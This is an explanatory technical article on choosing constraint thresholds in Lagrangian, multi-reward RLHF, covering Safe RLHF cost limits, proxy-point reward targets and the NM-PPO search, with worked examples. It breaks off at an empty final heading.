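# Choosing constraint thresholds for Lagrangian reinforcement learning with multiple reward models

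## What a threshold does in constrained training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It suits qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Developers usually care about several qualities, and these can conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful one. Constrained RLHF maximizes the model's average score on one quality while holding its average score on another to a fixed number, the threshold. If the second score measures harm, the threshold is a cost limit, which the average may not exceed. If it measures something desirable, the threshold is a reward target, which the average must at least reach or, in some versions, match exactly.

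The threshold determines how much helpfulness the developer trades for safety, but someone has to choose it in the units of a learned score, which have no obvious meaning.

### Learning scores from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to preferred answers. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most experiments with thresholds use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training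 on text. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but RLHF remains the main tool for preferences that no program can check.

Annotators typically see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

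$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model learns its scores by minimizing the average, over all the comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

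The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points below. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding the same offset to every score on a prompt fits the comparisons equally well, but it can change whether an average score meets a fixed threshold.

A cost model is a reward model trained to score harm. Annotators mark the more harmful of two answers, and the same loss trains the model to give that answer the higher score.

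### Why developers use several reward models

One reason to score helpfulness and harm separately is that annotators weigh them differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which joined constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other follows the request in well-organized detail. If asked only which answer is better, each annotator has to make the tradeoff privately. If asked about helpfulness and harm separately, they can say that the second answer is more helpful and also more harmful.

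Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. That difference is modest, but the researchers found a larger one when they spot-checked the labels. On average, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but under 80% of the combined ones. A model trained on the combined preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate scores.

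Another reason to keep scores separate is that a single score cannot represent groups of people who want different things, as *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that separation also lets developers retrain or replace one component without touching the others.

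A training algorithm needs one number to maximize, so the scores from the reward models have to be combined. The simplest way is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues describe several problems with this approach. Finding good weights takes a search over many training runs, and the best weights for a short run may not be the best for a long one. A rising sum can also hide a fall in one of its components. With a constraint, the designer specifies how much harm is acceptable on average, instead of how much harm should count against helpfulness, and the training procedure finds the weight.

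### The constrained problem

Write π for the policy, meaning the language model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, and π_ref for the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training. With a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

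E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The middle term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, this term keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model was trained on and whose language is known to be reasonable. The last part is the constraint that the average cost may not exceed the threshold τ.

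Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) introduced this form for language models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as standard. Safe RLHF first states a stricter requirement, that every answer to every prompt have a cost of at most zero, but constrains the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee the stricter version. A policy can therefore meet its limit while producing some very harmful answers, provided that enough harmless ones offset them.

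The problem can include more than two scores. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) states a general version in which the policy maximizes a weighted sum of several rewards and must satisfy a separate threshold for each of several others. A reward target is a cost limit with the signs reversed. For example, requiring an average reward of at least 3 is the same as requiring the average of its negative to be at most −3.

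### From the limit to a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda \tau, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The solution consists of a policy that maximizes L for the given λ and a λ that minimizes the resulting maximum. If λ is fixed, the final term λτ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem is then ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λc.

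That ordinary problem has an exact solution. Take one prompt and treat the probability π(y) of each answer as a free variable, subject only to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \lambda c(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

where ν is a constant that enforces the adding up. Solving for π(y), and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1, yields

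$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

with Z the sum of the numerators over all answers. Because the objective is concave in the probabilities, this point is the maximum. The best policy is thus the reference policy reweighted: answers with a high reward net of priced cost gain probability, and the others lose it. A small β makes the reweighting sharp, and a large β keeps it mild. With several constraints, the sum of all the costs, each times its own multiplier, takes the place of λc.

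What happens to the average cost as λ changes? Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the answer by differentiating the reweighted policy:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big] \le 0$$

A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost, and it lowers the average as long as the policy still gives some probability to answers of different cost. This makes the threshold usable, because if the average is above τ, λ is too low, and raising it brings the average down to τ.

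A language model has too many possible answers to compute the reweighted policy by listing them, and a network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, so PPO approximates it. Safe RLHF samples a batch of answers, scores them with the reward and cost models, updates the language model on a combination of reward and cost at the current λ, and then updates λ. λ rises when a moving average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Li and colleagues warn that this can make the policy and λ oscillate.

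In that implementation, Dai and colleagues depart from the formula above by attaching half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the penalty's weight is β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. The pull toward the reference policy therefore grows with λ, and very large multipliers have less effect than in the textbook solution.

### An example with two answers

In this example, a single prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference policy. A is helpful and harmful, with a reward of 2 and a cost of +1. B is neither helpful nor harmful, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. We set β to 1.

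The net score of A is 2 − λ and that of B is λ, so the reweighted policy chooses A with probability σ(2 − 2λ). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the general rule that, for two candidates, the log-odds shift from the reference policy's by the gap in combined score divided by the KL weight. If p is the probability of A, the average cost is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

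A limit of 0 requires p to be one half, so 2 − 2λ = 0 and λ = 1. At this λ, the cost of A exactly cancels its advantage in reward, and the trained policy is the same as the reference policy. It meets the limit even though it gives the harmful answer half the time. A limit of −0.5 requires p to be one quarter, so 2 − 2λ = −1.10 and λ is about 1.55. The table shows a wider range of limits.

| Cost limit τ | λ | Probability of A | Average cost | Average reward |
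|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.55 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 2.47 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The constraint is slack only in the top row, where the limit is 0.9. With no constraint, the best policy gives A with probability σ(2), about 0.88, for an average cost of about 0.76. That is already below the limit, so λ is 0 and the result is plain RLHF. Any other limit above 0.76 would produce the same policy. In the Lagrangian, when the average cost is below τ, the term λ(τ − average cost) is positive for any positive λ, so minimizing over λ sets λ to 0. An equality constraint behaves differently because its multiplier can be negative. Forcing the average cost to be exactly 0.9 would take a λ of about −0.47, which in effect rewards harm.

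At the other end, no policy can have an average cost below −1, because B, the least harmful answer, has a cost of −1. A limit of −1.2 is therefore infeasible. Training toward it would raise λ without end, and the reward would count for less and less in the combined score. A policy that always answers B meets a limit of exactly −1, but no finite λ produces that policy.

For this reason, the theory usually assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a margin, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Latham and Moharrami show that λ is then at most the difference between the best unconstrained objective and that policy's objective, divided by the policy's margin. In the example, the policy that always answers B has an objective of −0.69 (no reward, minus the KL penalty), the unconstrained best is 1.43, and the margin at a limit of 0 is 1, so λ is at most 2.13. At a limit of −0.9, the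 margin is only 0.1 and the bound is ten times higher. The bound is loose in both cases, but it shows which limits can lead to a very large λ.

With several constraints, one policy has to meet all the limits at once, and limits that are feasible separately can be infeasible together. In the example, an added target of at least 1.5 for the average reward would require A at least three quarters of the time, while a cost limit of 0 allows A at most half the time, so a policy could meet either limit but not both. Overlapping scores cause a milder problem. Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal multipliers are unique when no combination of the constrained scores is constant across the answers to each prompt. Two copies of the same cost model would violate this condition, and the split between their multipliers would be arbitrary because only the sum would matter.

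### Choosing a limit is choosing a price

The same pattern appears with a real model. Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and kept the one with the highest r − λc, without retraining the model. They calculated λ for a series of cost limits, τ. For limits of −2 and −3, λ was 0 because the average cost without any penalty was already −3.50. It was 0.61 at −4, 1.66 at −4.25, and 17.4 at −4.5. A limit of −5 was infeasible. The steps from −4 to −4.25 and from −4.25 to −4.5 are the same size, but the second multiplied λ by about ten and lowered the average cost by only 0.14.

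A developer who picks τ therefore picks λ indirectly, and the relation between the two depends on the prompts, the reference policy, both scoring models and β. Huang and colleagues sample answers from the reference policy, score them, compute the λ that corresponds to the chosen thresholds, and then train the language model once with that λ fixed. In the exact theory, fixing λ loses nothing, because every policy that solves the constrained problem also solves an unconstrained one at the right fixed weight. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable objective rises as the limit is loosened. At a limit of 0 in the two-answer example, where λ is 1, loosening the limit by 0.1 raises that objective by about 0.095.

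The main reason not to set λ by hand is that the right value can be hard to hit. If β in the example is reduced from 1 to 0.1, the value that Dai and colleagues used, all the limits between −0.9 and 0.9 correspond to multipliers between 0.85 and 1.15. A hand-set weight of 0.8 then gives A about 98% of the time, and a weight of 1.2 gives it about 2% of the time. Real prompts differ in their gaps between answers, which makes the switch more gradual, but the right weight is still hard to find by hand.

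Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality at the expense of the other, and that weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. This is decent evidence that a threshold is easier to work with than a coarse search over weights. But another fixed weight might have matched the adaptive multiplier, and the theory suggests that one probably could.

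A limit also controls only what the cost model measures. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the selected answers, its ratings hardly differed between a λ of 0, the calibrated 0.6 and a much stricter 2.0, although the scores from separately trained reward and cost models changed clearly. They argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models. That explanation is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the change in the learned scores a human reader would notice.

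Published methods set τ in four main ways. Moskovitz and colleagues set reward targets at proxy points, the scores at which overoptimization begins and true quality starts to fall while the reward model's score still rises. Dai and colleagues train the cost model on labels of safe and unsafe answers, so that zero marks the boundary between the two and the limit can be measured from it. Huang and colleagues require the trained policy to beat the starting model's average safety score by a chosen margin. A fourth group of methods, which Chittepu and colleagues survey briefly, constrains something other than the average score, such as the whole distribution of costs.

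## Reward targets set where overoptimization begins

Moskovitz and colleagues derive reward targets from measurement. They propose raising each reward only to its proxy point, where overoptimization begins. An overoptimized language model may, for example, become wordy or invent details that make it sound expert. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented overoptimization for single reward models in 2022, and Moskovitz and colleagues later studied several rewards together.

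The argument for setting a reward's target at its proxy point is that a higher score goes with better answers up to that point and worse answers beyond it. A lower target would therefore waste a useful signal, and a higher one would do harm. A developer can look for this point by experiment instead of judging how much of a learned score is enough, which is otherwise the hard part of choosing a threshold. The developer also doesn't have to set the weights by hand. Training length should matter less too, since extra steps no longer push the scores up.

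### Why early stopping fails with several rewards

With only one reward, a developer can avoid overoptimization more simply by collecting fresh human ratings throughout training and stopping when they decline. This is expensive but needs no constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this method fails with several rewards, because each has its own proxy point and training can reach those points at different times.

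Suppose a reward for fluency reaches its proxy point after 40,000 steps and a reward for relevance after 100,000. Stopping at 40,000 steps leaves relevance short of its best value, while continuing to 100,000 overoptimizes fluency for 60,000 steps. Overall quality probably peaks in between, when neither reward is at its proxy point. In principle, the developer could reweight the sum so that both rewards reach their proxy points together, but would then have to search for fixed weights again. With constraints, fluency can stop rising at 40,000 steps while relevance continues to improve.

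Recent experiments show that rewards progress on different schedules. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with equally weighted rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. The formatting reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising, and rose sharply only after correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and also found that some objectives level off early but keep taking the same share of the training updates. In both cases the early reward stopped rising but didn't become misleading, so these experiments don't support the claim that rewards have proxy points.

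Both teams respond by changing the weights during training, but their rules differ from that of Moskovitz and colleagues. He and colleagues weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores in a batch divided by their mean, so a reward whose scores barely vary counts for little. This rule needs no ground-truth evaluation, but it can't detect overoptimization. One of the rewards in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments is either 0 or 1 for each answer, and its target is an average of 0.48. At that average, its standard deviation is 0.50 and its coefficient of variation is 1.04. He and colleagues' rule would still give it substantial weight at the point where Moskovitz and colleagues stop raising it.

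The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists early-stopping indicators among current remedies for overoptimization, along with methods that bound or reshape the reward.

### The test setting

Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model read a snippet of conversation and wrote the next utterance. The dataset had about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

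They used two rewards, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR compares the model's utterance with what the human speaker said next and gives credit for matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the model's utterance in the same category as the human one, such as informing or questioning, and 0 otherwise. Neither reward is a model trained on people's comparisons, and both have fixed units.

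Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers built a ground-truth evaluation from six other automatic metrics. Three measure overlap with the human utterance, and three measure the diversity of the model's output, for instance through its range of three-word sequences. The researchers rescaled each metric's observed values to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

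The researchers chose these metrics so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, and say that they were not trying to model human preferences. This is reasonable for a study of remedies, because a remedy can only be tested where the problem occurs. The experiments test what a developer can gain from proxy points that are known to exist, but they can't show how often proxy points arise in practice or how sharp they are.

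### Finding the joint proxy point

The procedure starts with PPO runs on a single reward, five on METEOR and five on intent. These runs have no KL penalty, so the policy can move well past the proxy point, and the measurements cover both sides of it. In each set of runs, the evaluation score rose and then fell, both as the reward increased and as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew.

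At regular intervals the researchers recorded three numbers: the average intent score u, the average METEOR score v, and the evaluation score q. They then fitted a surface that predicts q from u and v, and took its highest point as the pair of targets:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(q_k - f(u_k, v_k)\big)^2, \qquad (\tau_u, \tau_v) = \arg\max_{u,v}\; \hat f(u,v)$$

Here f is a polynomial of degree 10, which can rise sharply where there are no measurements, so its highest point could be meaningless. The researchers therefore estimated the density of measurements across the plane and ignored the surface wherever that density was below 50 per square unit. They call this step purely heuristic. The highest remaining point was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. This point is predicted from the fitted surface, and none of the single-reward runs had reached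 it.

The peak's location comes from fitting a polynomial of degree 10 in two variables, which has 66 coefficients. With the default 20 evaluations per run, the ten runs supply about 200 measurements, which is enough for a fit but not many for such a flexible curve. The researchers also tried 10 and 5 evaluations per run, and the peak stayed in the same region of the plot, which is somewhat reassuring. But 5 evaluations per run give only about 50 measurements, fewer than the number of coefficients. Many different polynomials would then fit equally well, so the peak's location must depend partly on the mask and the fitting routine.

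The procedure also assumes that two average scores are enough to predict quality, but two policies can have the same averages and write very different text. The policies used to build the surface were trained on one reward without a KL penalty, whereas the constrained policy has to meet both targets while staying close to the reference policy. This difference may well help the method, since policies closer to the reference policy tend to write more normal text. But the assumption can fail. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the method with one learned reward model and found that the ground-truth score kept changing while the reward stayed near its threshold.

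### Why the joint point differs from the separate ones

A simpler procedure would use the peak of each single-reward curve as the target for that reward. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these peaks differ from the joint peak, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

Let u and v again be two average rewards, both 0 before training, and let the true quality be

$$q(u,v) = -(u-1)^2 - (v-1)^2$$

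so that the best targets are 1 and 1. Now train on u alone. If the rewards are correlated, v moves as well, say as v = ρu. Quality along this path is −(u − 1)² − (ρu − 1)², and setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$u^* = \frac{1+\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

If ρ is 0, quality peaks at u = 1, which is the correct target. If ρ is 0.5, it peaks at u = 1.2, because the accompanying rise in v at first outweighs the harm from raising u past 1. By symmetry, a run on v alone also peaks at 1.2, so a developer who used the separate peaks would set both targets too high and lower quality by 0.08. Negative correlation causes a larger loss in this example. If ρ is −0.5, each run peaks at 0.4, because raising one reward lowers the other, and setting both targets to 0.4 lowers quality by 0.72.

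The rewards can also interact without being correlated. If the best value of u depends on v, a run that leaves v at its starting value will find the wrong peak for u. In either case, the separate curves show quality along two paths, and the combined targets define a point that is on neither path.

### Why KL divergence becomes the objective

With both rewards tied to targets, something else has to serve as the objective. Moskovitz and colleagues use the negative KL divergence from the reference policy, which in the exact-target version gives

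$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] = \tau_1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] = \tau_2$$

On its own, this objective would leave the model unchanged, since the reference policy has a divergence of zero. The reward targets force the model to change. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, the reward drives the change and the constraint limits it.

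This reversal makes sense because many policies average 0.48 on intent and 0.23 on METEOR, and some of them write badly in ways that neither score measures. The KL objective selects the one that changes the reference policy least. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that training uses up to gain reward, and on that view the method reaches the targets using as little of it as possible.

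As with a cost limit, the exact solution is a reweighted reference policy. The weights are proportional to exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂), with the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ chosen so that both average rewards meet their targets. At most one policy solves the problem, because KL divergence is strictly convex in the answer probabilities and the constraints are linear in them. Either multiplier can be negative, because each average must equal its target exactly.

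The researchers compared this version, ξ-PPO, with several alternatives. The Greek letters in the names are their symbols for the multipliers.

| Method | Objective | Requirement on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Small squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | None beyond the objective |
| All-PPO | High weighted sum of rewards | At most its target |
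| μ-PPO | Small KL divergence | At least its target |
| ξ-PPO | Small KL divergence | Equal to its target |

The PPO baseline already constrains the KL divergence. Its KL weight starts at 0.2, rises when the divergence is above 0.5 and falls when it is below, so the weight acts as a Lagrange multiplier with a threshold of 0.5. The reward weights, however, are fixed.

PPO-SAT builds the proxy points into the reward as a penalty, −Σ αᵢ(rᵢ − τᵢ)². Someone still has to choose the weights αᵢ, which constraints are meant to make unnecessary. The penalty also slightly favors answers with the wrong intent. The intent score is always 0 or 1 and its target is 0.48, so an answer with the right intent has a squared distance of 0.27 and one with the wrong intent has 0.23. A constraint on the average intent score avoids this problem.

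μ-PPO stops weighting a reward once it is above its target. This simplifies training, but nothing then pushes the reward back down if progress on the other one carries it past its proxy point. ξ-PPO does push it back. All-PPO keeps both rewards below their proxy points, but its objective still calls for raising them, so the objective and the constraints work against each other.

### How the methods performed

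Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. To keep tuning budgets similar, they allowed PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find good fixed weights, since locating the proxy points had also taken ten runs. The best weights for PPO were 1 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse than either, probably because its training was less stable. The constraints mostly worked as intended: ξ-PPO settled close to both targets, All-PPO stayed below them, and μ-PPO reached them but kept rising on intent. The researchers suggest that this overshoot explains why μ-PPO finished slightly behind. That fits their theory, since the only method that held both rewards at their proxy points did best, but the gap between the two is small.

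It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. ξ-PPO differs from PPO in its objective, its adaptive weights and its knowledge of the proxy points. All-PPO also has adaptive weights and the same proxy points, so its weaker result suggests that the KL objective matters. Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that the main benefit comes from adjusting the policy and the weights together, and note that training with weights fixed at the optimal multipliers may not converge to the solution. But when KL divergence is the objective, the right fixed weights lead, in theory, to the same policy. Any advantage of adaptive weights would have to come from the limits of real training, such as imperfect optimization or a network that can't represent the ideal policy. Lu and colleagues make the related argument that the set of tradeoffs a language model can reach during training is not convex,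 and that fixed weights miss some of the best ones. A run of ξ-PPO with its final multipliers fixed from the start would have helped to show whether adapting the weights matters.

To test whether proxy points are the right targets, Moskovitz and colleagues tried targets 10% lower (about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR) and 10% higher (about 0.53 and 0.25). With the lower targets, the evaluation score improved faster at first, because the model met them early and training could then focus on reducing the KL divergence, but it levelled off at a lower value. The higher targets also led to worse performance, which the researchers attribute to training ignoring the KL objective and pushing the rewards past the point where they were useful.

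The result for the lower targets is good evidence that setting targets below the proxy points wastes a useful signal. The result for the higher targets could reflect infeasibility instead of overoptimization. The surface covered intent scores from roughly 0.42 to 0.52, so a target of 0.53 lies just outside it, and perhaps no policy that GPT-2 could learn would combine that score with a METEOR score of 0.25. Infeasible targets would also weaken the KL objective, because this implementation subtracts the bounded weights on unmet rewards from the weight on KL divergence. The effect would then look much like overoptimization. With only two alternatives tested, the results suggest only that the best target lies somewhere between 10% below the proxy points and 10% above.

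Another comparison ran ξ-PPO with targets set at the separate proxy points instead of the joint ones. The joint targets gave better evaluation scores. Since the method and rewards were the same, this is the cleanest evidence that a developer should locate the targets jointly.

Finally, the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each and the settings they had tuned for the original length. ξ-PPO was more stable, as one would expect if fixed weights suit only one training length. But one of its runs became unstable at about twice the usual length, with a METEOR score below the target and a drop in the evaluation score. Holding a target for a long time is harder than reaching it because the multipliers in this kind of training can oscillate.

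The experiments compare ways of training a weak model toward an artificial measure. In one test conversation, a speaker says New York University rejected them, and the human reply expresses sympathy. The PPO model generated a question about what the speaker was trying to hide, and the ξ-PPO model generated "What did you do?" Neither is a good reply. The ranking of the training methods might change with a capable model, which would have many more ways to raise a score.

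### Searching for the targets in a single run

Finding the joint point takes ten runs before the real training begins, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets during a single run. Their method, NM-PPO, uses the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which searches for a function's maximum using only the function's values, without derivatives.

For two rewards, the algorithm keeps three target pairs, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the model until its average scores match a pair, and the researchers then score the model with the ground-truth evaluation. Once all three pairs have a score, the algorithm replaces the worst one. It reflects that pair through the midpoint of the other two, trains toward the new targets and evaluates again. If the new pair is the best so far, the algorithm tries a point twice as far in the same direction. If the new pair is poor, it tries a point halfway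 between the worst pair and the midpoint. If that fails too, it shrinks the triangle toward the best pair.

Suppose the worst pair is an intent score of 0.42 and a METEOR score of 0.17, and the other two are (0.46, 0.18) and (0.44, 0.21). The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.195), so the reflected pair is (0.48, 0.22). If that is the best pair yet, the algorithm tries (0.51, 0.245). If it performs badly, the algorithm tries about (0.435, 0.183).

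Every step of this search requires more training, and the researchers made several adjustments to make it practical. They chose the triangle's starting points by making small random changes to the reference policy's scores. When they drew the points from the whole range of possible scores instead, the algorithm proposed targets the model could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They also limited training toward any one pair to an eighth of the total steps, because otherwise the model often spent most of the run on targets that were hard or impossible to meet. If the model hadn't reached a pair by then, they evaluated it anyway, which means the algorithm assigned that pair a score from a different point.

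The third adjustment reused earlier evaluations. If both targets in a new pair were within 5% of an earlier pair, the algorithm took the earlier score without further training. This saves a lot of time, but the tolerance is coarse for such a narrow range of targets. Around an intent target of 0.48, it spans about 0.46 to 0.50, nearly half the range in the fitted surface. Reusing a score also assumes that the model would score equally well if it returned to the same targets later. That holds if ξ-PPO always finds the one policy closest to the reference policy, but not necessarily if it only gets close to that policy.

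NM-PPO ran for 256,000 steps, twice the length of a normal run. The ten preliminary runs and the final ξ-PPO run together take about 1.4 million steps, so NM-PPO needed less than a fifth as many. It took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 to 10 for each ordinary run. NM-PPO still achieved strong evaluation scores, and its path through the target pairs closely followed the shape of the fitted surface. Some runs reached the surface's highest point, and at least one stopped at a lower peak. This agreement also supports the fitted surface, because NM-PPO did not use it in the search.

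Like all the methods in the comparison, NM-PPO still needs the ground-truth evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough resources could occasionally pause training to collect human ratings, but they would prefer a method that doesn't need them. Noisy ratings could easily mislead the search because it makes decisions from a small number of evaluations, and the experiments don't test this because they use automatic metrics.

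The researchers' main caveat is that the region of feasible target pairs is small. Since the starting triangle lies near the reference policy's scores, there is a moderate chance that one of its corners performs reasonably well before any search. They call for tests on problems with larger feasible regions and more than two rewards. They later ran one such test with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, as a third reward. NM-PPO again did better than PPO, which this time had 15 tuning runs, and used a third as many training steps in total. However, BLEU is also one of the six metrics in their evaluation score, so adding it as a reward probably made the problem easier than adding a third learned reward model would have.

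## Cost limits set at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers

Finding a proxy point takes repeated training runs and a ground-truth evaluation. Annotators can supply a reference point for harm more directly, because they can judge whether a single answer is safe as well as which of two answers is more harmful. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on both kinds of judgment, so that safe answers tend to score below zero and unsafe ones above it. A developer can then set the cost limit at or below zero before training the language model.

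### How labels give zero a meaning

Annotators checked each answer, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm, lying and controversial political topics. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt by harmlessness.

Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. If y_w is the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the loss on that pair is

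$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(x,y_w)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two are classification terms, which are small when the sign of each cost matches its label.

Dai and colleagues point out that the classification terms are comparisons too. Imagine an answer y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an answer y is more harmful than y₀ is

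$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(c(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

Labeling y unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(c). Labeling it safe is the opposite judgment, with probability 1 − σ(c) = σ(−c), so σ(s·c) covers both cases. Nobody has to write the borderline answer y₀, because only its cost enters the formula.

The labels remove the free offset. Suppose a harmful answer labeled unsafe has a cost of 1.5 and a refusal labeled safe has a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.08 and the classification terms add 0.51, for a total loss of 0.59. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but it puts the refusal on the wrong side of zero and raises the total to 1.42. Subtracting 2 puts the harmful answer on the wrong side and gives a total of 1.10. The best offset for this pair is −0.25, which places the two answers at equal distances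 from zero. Because the labels give every prompt the same zero, an offset on one prompt can't distort the average cost without changing the loss.

The anchor also has practical advantages. An organization can write a rule for what counts as safe and annotators can apply it, whereas nobody can judge directly whether an average cost of −4 is acceptable. Annotators provide the labels in the same work as the comparisons, so the developer needs no exploratory training runs to set the limit. The boundary also depends on the rule, not the language model, so in principle it stays the same as the model improves.

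Costs can also be read as probabilities, which gives meaning to limits other than zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, assume that a person labels an answer with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c). A cost of 0 then means even odds, and a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5%. This reading requires well-calibrated costs, which the loss doesn't guarantee because the same scores also have to fit the comparisons. If all the sampled answers to a prompt are safe, lowering their costs together keeps reducing the loss, so the costs can keep falling until training ends or an added penalty on large scores stops them. The labels therefore determine the sign of a cost more reliably than its size, even though an average cost depends heavily on size.

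### The limits used in Safe RLHF

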